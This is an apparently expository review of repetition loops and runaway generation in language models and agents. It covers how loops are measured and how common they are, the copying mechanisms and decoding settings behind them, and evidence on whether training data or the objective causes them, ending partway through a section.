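# Repetition loops and runaway generation in language models and agents under open-ended and self-referential instructions

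## What are repetition loops and runaway generation, and how are they counted?

A repetition loop is a failure in which a language model writes the same text again and again instead of finishing its answer. Runaway generation is the broader failure in which output continues past any useful end point, with or without repetition, until something outside the model cuts it off. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (Van Strien, 2026) describes a simple case. OvisOCR2, a model that transcribes scanned pages, received a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal. It wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." 1,490 times and stopped only when it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. Three other models wrote the same sentence once on a blank page and then ended normally. The case comes from a November 2026 leaderboard that compares 26 transcription models on 2,165 pages.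 Nineteen of them got stuck in a loop on at least one page, and the worst did so on more than 6% of the pages.

### How a model writes and how it stops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given text it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A decoding rule picks one, the software appends it, and the model computes again with the longer text as its input. The probability of a whole output y1 … yT after a prompt C is therefore a product:

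p(y1 … yT | C) = p(y1 | C) × p(y2 | C, y1) × … × p(yT | C, y1 … yT−1)

Each token the model has written thus helps to determine the ones that follow, including any sentence it has already repeated.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so no random choice can break a cycle. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after the software adjusts them for temperature by raising each to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to sum to one. A temperature below one makes the probabilities more uneven, a temperature above one makes them more even, and zero is equivalent to greedy decoding.

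The output ends when the decoding rule picks a special end token from the vocabulary, often written EOS. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that greedy decoding can continue forever without picking this token. Operators therefore set an output cap, the largest number of tokens the system allows in one response.

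Models acquire these habits in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then makes it an assistant, using example answers, human or automatic preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. An agent is such a model run repeatedly with tools, like a search engine or a command line, with each result fed back as new input. The harness, the software around the model, calls it, runs the tools and controls when the calls stop, so an agent can end each output correctly and still never end the job.

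### Five behaviours that go by the name of looping

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same string of tokens, as on the blank page. The string can be a single word. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported, in *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, that Claude Opus 4.6 had filled about a thousand tokens of its written reasoning with the word "are". Sometimes the text around the repeated part keeps changing. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right, but the model wrote "Volans" for entries 48 to 88, while still numbering them correctly.

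A semantic loop returns to the same idea or step in different words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reasoning model working on a competition problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model re-derived several times that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order, and later began repeating that statement verbatim. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) also found that sentences repeated in meaning before they repeated exactly. Larger models do this too. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with better coding, better vision*, the documentation for Opus 4.7 includes a 25,000-word stretch of second-guessing over a single biology question.

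Verbatim repetition and repetition of meaning can overlap. In lmccall's forum post *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, GPT-5.4-mini was supposed to recommend several software tools but kept naming one, Repotoire. It repeated the name verbatim, and between the repeats it wrote remarks such as "stop looping" and "Move on", which had a similar meaning but seldom quite the same wording.

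Penalizing repetition is the easiest way to produce runaway generation without repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues raised the repetition penalty, a setting that makes already used tokens less probable, to 1.30 on the slightly larger Gemma 4 E4B. For one programming prompt, 22 of 30 outputs then ran to the length limit, and their code got steadily worse. One output contained an invented command, `writable!`, because the penalty had made the correct `writeln!` less probable after its earlier uses.

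When a conversation cannot close, the fault is in the exchange, though each message may be normal. Suppose two chat programs have agreed on a meeting time. One thanks the other, the other wishes it a good day, the first returns the wish, and so on. Every message is short and finishes with an end token, which ends the message but not the conversation. In *Workspace Agent stuck in a loop*, a ChatGPT user describes a related problem between a person and an agent. The agent, running GPT-5.5, gave the same reply to every later message until the user reset the thread.

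Finally, in an agent stall, the agent keeps acting without making progress. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it received the same coordinates each time.

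### Open-ended and self-referential instructions

An open-ended instruction, such as "write whatever you like", sets no task and no condition for being finished. A self-referential instruction makes the model's own nature, state or output the subject of its work. An open-ended instruction need not be self-referential, since a model told to write whatever it likes can produce a story about a lighthouse. "Name the company that trained you" is self-referential but not open-ended, because one word completes it. "Keep describing what is going on inside you" is both.

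Most of the available counts come from prompts that are neither open-ended nor self-referential, such as requests to transcribe a page, list the constellations or solve a competition problem. The counts may therefore not apply to either kind of instruction. The older experiments, in which a model continued a passage from Wikipedia, are closer to the open-ended case, although they gave the model no instruction.

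### Measures of repetition

The oldest measure in common use is the share of repeated n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, write it, for a text of L tokens, as

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (L − n + 1)

The denominator is the total number of n-grams in the text. If each word is one token, the string "stop the loop stop the loop stop the loop" has nine tokens and eight 2-grams. Only three of those 2-grams are distinct ("stop the", "the loop", "loop stop"), so rep-2 = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. On the blank page, where each repetition took about 11 tokens, rep-2 is roughly 0.999. Good text also scores above zero. The instruction-tuning datasets that Li and colleagues used had rep-2 scores between 5.5% and 10.3%. Because rep-n averages over the whole text, a long correct answer with a short loop at its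 end can score about the same as an answer with many stock phrases.

Pipis and colleagues instead use a yes-or-no rule, under which a response loops if some 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. The nine-word string is too short to contain a 30-gram, but it just meets a scaled-down rule that requires some 3-gram to appear at least three times, since "stop the loop" occurs three times. A loop with a period of p tokens repeats the same 30-gram every p tokens, so it must run for at least 30 + 19p tokens to meet the full rule. That is 239 tokens for the fox sentence and 1,930 for a paragraph of 100 tokens. A low output cap can cut off a loop of long paragraphs before it meets the rule.

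If the string is instead "stop the loop end this cycle quit repeating now", it makes the same demand three times in nine different words. Its rep-2 is 0 and no 3-gram recurs, so it scores the same on both measures as a text with no repetition.

The non-termination ratio leaves the words aside and looks only at length. Welleck and colleagues define it as

r_L = (number of outputs with at least L tokens) / (number of all outputs)

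With greedy decoding and L = 500, the ratio was 37.91% for GPT-2, an early model, after further training on Wikipedia articles. L has to be well above the length of a legitimate answer, or the ratio counts thorough answers as failures.

Van Strien's check works on saved text, when no record remains of why the output ended. The compression program zlib replaces a string that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier place, so repetitive text shrinks more. The ratio is

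compressed size of the last 500 characters / original size of the last 500 characters

and the check reports a loop when the ratio falls below 0.3 in a text of at least 3,000 characters. The fox page scores 0.116. Restricting the check to the tail helps because a page may begin with a correct transcription and loop only afterwards. On the leaderboard data the check found 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly reported 51 of about 40,000 normal ones, though van Strien had chosen the thresholds on those same pages. On a second collection it found 392 of 412, with 75 false reports among 7,650 outputs.

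The measures disagree in a regular way, which follows from their definitions:

| Output | High rep-n? | 30-gram rule? | Length reaches L? | Low tail ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence repeated up to the cap | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Endless numbered list, "779. S, 780. E" | partly | no | yes | no |
| Dense page of real text, longer than the cap | no | no | yes | no |
| Semantic loop that ends by itself | no | no | no | no |
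| Valid table with many empty cells | yes | possibly | no | often |

Exact matching misses the numbered list because the numbers change on every pass. For some lists, Lazaridis and colleagues solve this by removing the list markers and then looking for four identical lines in a row, which catches the repeated "Volans". Their detector combines this check with a test for exact repetition at the end of the output. It had a precision of 0.878 and a recall of 0.818 against blinded human judgement on 81 outputs, so roughly one alarm in eight was false and it missed nearly one loop in five.

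"Cut off" and "looped" should be counted separately because a dense page can reach the token cap without looping. On van Strien's book pages, the two categories nearly coincided because the caps were far above the length of a real page. On historical newspapers, 190 pages reached a cap of 16,384 tokens, but fewer than half of them were loops. The rest held more text than the cap allowed. A looped page needs a retry or another model, while a page that was cut off because of its length needs a higher cap. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines persistent looping as repeating identical content without reaching a natural end within the budget. This definition avoids mistaking long pages for loops, but it excludes every loop from which a model escapes.

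Repetition detectors can also flag correct output as a loop. *False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a Cursor user who asked for an internet address in binary form. Cursor's detector misclassified a long, correct run of zeros as a loop and cut the answer short.

Detecting semantic loops requires a reader or access to the model's internals, and many annotation schemes deliberately exclude them. The labelling instructions in *Right On Q* (2026) require about eight consecutive repetitions, or about 1,000 characters of stuck text, and exclude a derivation redone in other words: "Rewording is not a stuck text, however unproductive." Zhang and colleagues put such text in a separate category, excessive reflection, in which the model keeps revisiting similar issues after it has stopped making useful progress. Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over each sentence,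 sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, and found that the text cycled through the same few clusters while the wording was still changing. This method does not work on commercial models whose activations are unavailable.

Repetition in agents is counted by step. Chen and colleagues call a step a repeat if both the tool call and its result match an earlier step, and the loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat. Running the same tests again after changing the code does not count if the result is different. But if an agent checks every minute whether a job has finished, the second identical "not finished" counts as a repeat. A single repeat is enough to count the whole run as a loop, even if the agent recovers at once. The measure also misses agents that try endless small variations of a useless search. OpenHands, a software platform for coding agents, reports an agent as stuck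 only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

### How common loops are

Loop rates depend heavily on the prompt, so a single figure would mislead. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran small open models at their default settings. On prose prompts, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. On prompts for structured output, such as records and itemised lists, they looped in 21% and 16%, and three other models ranged from 1% to 34%. Lazaridis and colleagues saw Gemma 4 E2B loop in seven of eight attempts at the constellation list. They also counted 46 loops in 384 outputs (12%) from four Gemma 4 models on a separate set of list prompts, most of which reworded known triggers.

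Text recognition is one of the few fields with figures from everyday use. Developers have no correct transcriptions to compare with in that setting, so they use the repetition rate to measure quality. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) reports a rate of 4.17% on images from users and 2.88% on PDF files, down from 6.25% and 3.69% for the previous version. In *Failure modes that break VLM-powered OCR in production*, the document-processing company LlamaIndex traces some of its own outages partly to repetition loops.

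Large commercial models loop much less on ordinary work. Duan and colleagues found no loops from Claude Opus 4.1 on two standard benchmarks, compared with 5% to 7% on tasks selected because they provoke loops. Sherwood News reports a rate of about 0.1% for mild forms of the spiralling in Claude Opus 4.7. Agents repeat themselves more often under the strict rule of Chen and colleagues. An agent built on Qwen3-8B, with its full history available, repeated itself in 29.0% of runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls. Runs with repeats also fail more often. When the harness summarised older steps to save space, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs with a repeat and 12% of those without, although hard tasks may well cause both the repeats and the failures.

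Posts on developer forums add cases from products in daily use, but they give no rates, since people rarely report sessions that went well. They do show that loops can cost users money. *Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop (65k+ tokens billed)*, from January 2026, describes a user who was billed for about 65,000 tokens of a backspace character. The posts are poor evidence about causes. *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking* was posted within an hour of the model's release on Nvidia's hosting service, where the serving software could have caused the loop. The reports also conflict. One user in the thread *Gemini 3 Pro - Constant Looping* found that Gemini 3.1 broke off its loops after five or six rounds, whereas *Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks* describes an endless run of "Done". The report on the newest model, *GPT-5.6 Terra in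 Codex repeats the same project-specific status messages* (July 2026), describes a coding agent that showed the same two status lines several times in a row. The user could not tell whether the work was looping or only the display.

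## Why does a model that has begun to repeat keep repeating?

A loop keeps going because each repetition of a phrase usually makes the next one more probable. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues observed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which compared ways of picking tokens from a model's probabilities. They had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens for web pages, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings in 73.66% of outputs, compared with 0.22% for sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities and 0.28% for human text.

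The model assigns a higher probability to a loop than to good writing, so a more thorough search for probable text would not avoid loops. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while text produced by greedy decoding had one of 1.50. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a typical human token had a probability of about 0.08 and a typical greedy token about 0.67. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text does not maximise probability because people avoid stating the obvious, and they expected that larger models trained on the same objective would not solve the problem.

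Later results support this for models without post-training. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave the Pythia models, a family of open research models, the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and decoded greedily. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, repeated itself in 98.9% of cases. The rate was 82.5% at 1.4 billion parameters and 83.1% at 6.9 billion. Models can also loop without greedy decoding, as the Gemma 4 models that Lazaridis and colleagues tested did at their default temperature of 0.7.

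### How much each repetition adds

In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and collected three sets of 1,000 sentences: one from Wikipedia, one from books and one made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the resulting text to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every repetition. Because the model did not generate any of the text, the decoding rule could not affect these probabilities.

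Take the sentence "I love oranges." The comparison is between the probability of "oranges" after "I love" and its probability after "I love oranges. I love". For the n-th repetition of a sentence, the three measures are:

- TPₙ, the average probability of the sentence's tokens
- IPₙ, the share of its tokens that are more probable than they were the first time
- WRₙ, the share of its tokens that are more probable than the first time and also the most probable choice, so that greedy decoding would copy them

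After a single earlier occurrence, IP₁ was above 90% in all three sets. All three measures then rose almost steadily with further repetitions until they levelled off at a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even with strings of random tokens, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense. But sentences that were more probable at the start rose faster and reached higher ceilings. This makes greedy decoding prone to repetition, because it is designed to write sentences with a high initial probability.

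The model's probabilities for the repeated words rise with each pass through the loop, so it must be using the earlier copies. A model that took only the previous word into account could also loop, but its probabilities would be identical on every pass. Mahaut and Franzon found the same rise in Pythia over the first ten cycles of a loop. A training method called DITTO made the probabilities fall with repetition instead, so the rise is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues studied only verbatim repetition of whole sentences, so their numbers do not carry over to semantic loops. They also did not explain why a network reacts to repetition in this way.

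### The parts that copy

The leading candidate is a component called the induction head. A language model contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text and give some positions more weight than others. An induction head gives most of its weight to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. In the text "The red door opened. The red", the current token is "red" and the earlier "red" preceded "door", so the head raises the probability of "door". Once the model has written "door", the same procedure raises the probability of "opened", then the full stop, then "The", and it includes no rule for when to stop copying.

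A simplified calculation shows how such a head could produce self-reinforcement. Let a matching position count 20 times as much as any other, and let the text consist of 100 unrelated tokens followed by m copies of an 11-token sentence. Each copy adds one matching position and ten others, so the matches receive this share of the head's attention:

20m / (20m + 10m + 100)

The share is 0.15 after one copy, 0.40 after five and 0.57 after twenty, and it cannot exceed 0.67. It rises quickly and then flattens, much as the measured probabilities do. However, the weights are invented, and a real model combines the output of hundreds of heads.

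Induction heads exist because copying is useful. Models rely on them for in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports that earlier research found the heads appear abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminates most of this ability.

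The second candidate is a set of neurons, the units in the layers that process each position after the attention heads have gathered information. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small models. For each neuron, they measured how much its average activation increased from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. The increase was very large in a small number of neurons, and the activation of the strongest ones kept growing as the repetition went on. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the network. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle ones detect the repetition and the last ones carry out the copying.

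This evidence is only correlational, so a neuron that is active during a loop may be driving it or just responding to repetitive input. Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of two kinds of loop in Pythia-1.4B has the same limitation, because they measured the contributions of attention heads without switching any off. In one kind, the model started repeating by itself after ordinary text; in the other, the prompt already contained the phrase twice. The outputs were identical, but the model was confident from the first cycle in the spontaneous loops and only from around the second cycle in the prompted ones. Two heads favoured continuing the cycle in both cases. In the spontaneous loops, their contributions peaked only once the context held two copies of the phrase, while many other heads contributed a little from the start. Copying may therefore take over a loop that something else began.

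### What happens when researchers switch the parts off

Hiraoka and Inui set the activation of their repetition neurons to zero from the point where a text began to repeat. This removed the repetition from up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had less effect. They concluded that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem and left the rest unexplained.

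When the researchers instead raised the neurons' activation in texts that had not been repeating, more of the texts looped. In a typical example, about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying earlier text rather than producing particular words. But raising the activation of random neurons also produced many loops, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

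Doan and colleagues switched off attention heads as well as neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the strongest 3% of induction heads, 31 out of 1,024, sharply reduced repetition. But removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of it back. If induction heads were the only cause, removing more of them should not increase repetition.

Switching off the 31 heads also damaged other abilities. In the test, the model saw ten examples and then sorted short strings such as "XHXH" and "ZEWF" into patterned and unpatterned ones. Without the heads, the share of patterned strings it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40%, but lowered performance on the same task by 38 to 68 points. Neurons in the middle layers were a better target, because switching them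 off also reduced repetition but lowered performance by at most 7 points.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that induction heads cause loops by outweighing all the other heads. A co-author withdrew the paper in December 2025.

In the most recent of these experiments, Lazaridis and colleagues permanently edited a few components in each of four Gemma 4 models. They tested the edited models on prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the edits. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. As a control, they also made five random edits of the same size in each model.

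| Model | Components edited | Loops in 96 outputs, before → after | Better than every random edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | only with reasoning off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 | yes |
| 26B | 3 experts (blocks of neurons) | 9 → 6 | no |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 | only with reasoning on |

The result for E4B is good evidence that three particular neurons matter for looping, at least on these prompts. The evidence for the headline result, a single neuron in E2B, is much weaker. Reversing that neuron's effect removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to select it, but on the new test it only reduced the loops from 6 to 4, stopping five and causing three new ones. The method also doesn't point to a fixed circuit. When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to different loops on the same prompt, the top 100 overlapped by only about 10%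 in E4B and 20% in 31B.

The work on E2B also distinguishes entering a loop from continuing it. Layers 13 to 15 had the strongest influence on the next looping token, but the edits that best prevented loops were in layers 10 and 12, so the best place to prevent a loop is not necessarily the part of the network that produces the repeated word. When loops were removed, the share of E2B's outputs that ended naturally fell from 91% to 78%.

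Together, the interventions show that copying components help sustain loops, but that no known set of these components accounts for all loops. All the experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and none used self-referential instructions.

### Why temperature helps early and hardly at all later

Before a model's output becomes probabilities, each token has a score called a logit. The software divides the logits by the temperature T, so what counts is how far one token leads another. Suppose there are only two candidates, the token that continues the loop and one alternative, and the looping token leads by Δ logits. Then

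p(alternative) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

A lead of 2 might be typical before a loop sets in, and a lead of 8 after many repetitions:

| Lead of the looping token | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 8 logits | 0.0000016 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

At a temperature of 0.6, the alternative appears about once in 29 tokens with the smaller lead and once in about 600,000 with the larger one. With the larger lead, the model would nearly always reach an output cap of 16,384 tokens before producing the alternative. Raising the temperature to 1 still leaves a wait of about 3,000 tokens. The operator would need a temperature of 4 to bring the alternative's probability back to 0.12. In a real vocabulary with tens of thousands of tokens, that setting would make nonsense words common.

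In a real phrase, unlike in the example, some repeated tokens have a larger lead over the alternatives than others, so a model is most likely to leave the loop where it is least certain, perhaps at the start of a new sentence. But leaving is harder than the formula implies, because the earlier copies remain in the context after an unexpected token, and an induction head can match them again a few words later.

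Measurements agree with both halves of the calculation. For the early stage, Holtzman and colleagues found repetition in 0.22% of outputs at a temperature of 1 and 0.66% at 0.9, and it rose severely at lower temperatures. For the later stage, Mahaut and Franzon put several copies of a phrase into the prompt and then used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. Sampling helped less as the number of copies increased. When the model had started the loop itself, sampling often replaced the repeated phrase with a different one, which the model then repeated. In loops set up by the prompt, the output stayed close to the original phrase even with the most permissive settings.

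### Loops as a collapse

Some researchers borrow the language of dynamical systems and describe a loop as an attractor, a small set of states that a system falls into and stays in. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. At each position they take the model's log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary and treat them as a point in space. A text then becomes a path through that space. Let S(ε) be the share of all pairs of points on the path that are closer together than a distance ε. The correlation dimension d is the exponent in

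S(ε) ∝ ε^d, for small ε

If halving the distance leaves a quarter of the pairs, d is 2. Well-trained models give a d of about 6.5 for articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy, so halving the distance leaves about one pair in 90. In a perfect loop of 11 tokens, the path would visit the same 11 points forever. One pair in 11 would coincide exactly and would remain however small the distance, so d would be zero. The explicitly repetitive texts that Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured had an average d of 1.83.

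Unlike a count of repeated words, the correlation dimension should depend on the model's predictions of what comes next and not on spelling. Du and Tanaka-Ishii tested this with ten Japanese novels, each in the normal script and in a purely phonetic one. The change of script altered rep-2 by 29.8% on average and the correlation dimension by only 5.7%. The correlation dimension might therefore detect semantic loops, although they did not test it on any that a model had produced spontaneously. A low score would not identify a loop unambiguously, because other kinds of text also score below normal answers. Deliberately repetitive texts from GPT-4o scored 3.80, incoherent ones 3.96 and bland ones 4.51, compared with 5.04 for normal answers.

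Models with a lower dimension should also be more prone to collapse. Du and Tanaka-Ishii had eight models continue a long list of random names from its first half. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the lowest dimension, 3.54, and Yi1.5-34B had one of the highest, 8.89. The models' ranking by dimension closely matched their ranking on a separate test of long text completion, with a rank correlation of 0.952. However, the sample is small, and bigger models tend to do better on both tests.

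If loops are attractors, researchers should also be able to find the direction in which a model is pulled and push against it. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Pushing along the direction predicted by the theory reduced repetition, while pushing along random directions did not reliably reduce it. Repetition returned when the push was too strong. Because these models feed their own drafts back to themselves in a different way, the result is only suggestive for ordinary language models.

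Du and Tanaka-Ishii call such collapses "generally irreversible", but they did not test this by disturbing a model in the middle of a loop. Mahaut and Franzon's sampling experiment comes closer to such a test, and it suggests that a disturbed model often falls back into repetition, though not always of the same phrase. The attractor would then be repetition in general rather than one particular cycle. Its strength also depends on how much text the model takes into account. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave 17 models only their last two tokens as context and always chose the most probable next token. In eight of the models, at least 30% of random starting points led to a token that then repeated forever. With a window of 16 tokens, such end points vanished in four of the six models tested. Some models in everyday use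 also escape loops, as the user report on Gemini 3.1 showed.

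## Does the tendency come from the training data, the training objective or the network?

Models loop heavily under greedy decoding even without post-training, so the tendency must arise in pretraining. Researchers disagree about which part of pretraining is responsible. Some blame the training data, because people repeat words when they write and models may learn to do the same. Others blame the training objective, the score that training tries to improve, because it measures only how well the model predicts the next token of human text and doesn't assess the model's own long outputs. The network may also matter, since models trained on the same text can differ in architecture, vocabulary and training settings.

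### Words that many other words lead to

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) argued that language itself causes repetition. They analysed a simplified model in which each word depends only on the word before it. If Bᵢⱼ is the probability that word j follows word i, the inflow of word j is the sum over the whole vocabulary:

inflow(j) = Σᵢ Bᵢⱼ

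Suppose "in" follows "involved" with probability 0.8, "interested" with 0.9 and "participated" with 0.7. These probabilities add up to an inflow of 2.4 for "in" from three words alone, while the average inflow across all words cannot exceed 1. A text easily returns to a high-inflow word, and each time it does, it may start the same phrase again.

Fu and colleagues measured the overall tendency to repeat as

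R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The trace, tr(B²ᵏ), sums each word's probability of returning to itself after 2k steps, enough for two rounds of a k-word loop. The divisor uses ζn, the average number of words that can follow a given word, to average over the possible paths. With greedy decoding only one word can follow, so ζn is 1 and R can grow without limit. Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on R that rises with inflow.

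An upper bound shows that low inflow limits repetition, but doesn't show that high inflow produces it. The extension to real language models also assumes that each step's probabilities differ from the simplified ones only by small, independent random amounts. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because each pass through a loop pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues merged pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated n-grams was 0.733 with greedy decoding, 0.215 with sampling at a temperature of 0.75, and 0.156 with both merging and sampling. Human raters saw little difference in repetition between the merged model, which they scored 3.40, and greedy decoding, which they scored 3.34 (higher is better). The sample output from the merged model still has four nearly identical sentences about a battalion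 in Iraq.

Li and colleagues later tested why merging helps. Merging all high-inflow pairs, which covered 31.1% of the training words, reduced rep-2 in greedy output from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a passage covered 8.1% of the words and reduced rep-2 almost as much, to 43.62%. When they merged the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs, rep-2 rose to 52.41%. High inflow therefore seems to matter mainly for pairs that recur within a passage of the training text.

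### Training on more and less repetitive text

To test the influence of repetition in training data, Li and colleagues took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and legal documents. They sorted the passages in each collection by rep-2 and divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They then trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each part and had it continue test passages with greedy decoding. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data. But sorting by repetition probably also sorts by subject and style, so this experiment doesn't by itself show that repetition in the data was the cause.

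Their second experiment, repetition dropout, used the full collections. Whenever a pair of tokens occurred more than once in a passage, they hid it from the attention heads with a probability of 60% during training. The model then had to predict the next words without looking back at those pairs. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. The table gives rep-2 in percent:

| Collection | Human text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated pairs hidden |
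|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 3.56 | 47.05 | 38.33 | 9.78 |
| FreeLaw (legal text) | 2.77 | 51.74 | 38.82 | 10.15 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 4.53 | 73.96 | 63.43 | 25.24 |

The control shows that hiding just any tokens would not have had the same effect. But repetition dropout leaves the repeated words in the training text, and the model still has to predict them without using the earlier copies. The result is therefore at least as much evidence that loops come from learned copying as that they come from the data.

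Repetition dropout also made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikipedia, perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26 with repetition dropout and to 23.50 in the control. To find out where copying helps, Li and colleagues then hid earlier occurrences of repeated words from an ordinary GPT-2. The probability of words tied to the subject, such as the Latin name of a lobster in an article about that species, fell noticeably. Grammatical words and stock phrases were hardly affected. Learning to copy therefore helps a model predict text, because articles keep mentioning their subject.

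Larger models repeat less, up to a point. In OPT, a family of open models, rep-2 fell sharply up to about 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the model with 66 billion parameters still wrote very repetitive text. Instruction data had a larger effect on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% |
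| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 5.54% | 15.08% |
| Alpaca mixed with Wikipedia sentences | 9.67% | 41.63% |
| Wikipedia sentences in instruction format | 10.31% | 54.10% |

The order is consistent with the training data being the cause, but Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in many ways besides its repetition rate. Pipis and colleagues note that looping decreased as instruction data improved and models grew, then returned with reasoning models, whose training text contains a lot of backtracking.

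### What the objective adds

In standard pretraining, the loss for a text x₁ … x_T is

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a human text, but when it generates, the earlier tokens are its own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. One odd word can put the model in a context unlike those it trained on, where it is more likely to produce another odd word.

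Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They predicted that if a model's average error on human text is ε per token, its total error over T tokens of its own text should lie between Tε, if errors do not build up, and T²ε, in the worst case. When a small GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, its total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length.

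| Decoding | Extra error from build-up | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (keeps several candidate continuations) | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |

These figures show that errors build up, but not that the objective causes loops. All the outputs came from one model with one objective, so only the decoding rule varied. Beam search accumulated more extra error than greedy decoding but repeated itself less. Arora and colleagues also measured error against another GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia, rather than against human writers.

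Models also tend to predict repeated words when the preceding text is entirely human-written, a setting in which exposure bias cannot occur. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that a model's most probable next word had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human had written. Part of this gap would remain even in a perfect model, because always choosing the most probable word favours common words such as "the". *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether exposure bias is a serious problem.

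Separating the objective from the data requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, held the objective fixed. They trained the same small GPT-2 from scratch on three sets of 20,000 examples from Wikipedia, and counted how often its greedy output ended in a loop:

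- With original passages, 60.42% of outputs looped.
- With examples made of 30 random sentences, 96.04% looped. Such examples repeat more words than real passages do: 32.05% of their tokens had occurred in the previous 128, compared with 12.52% in the originals.
- With 30 random sentences chosen so that any five neighbours shared at most one token, usually the full stop, 1.67% looped.

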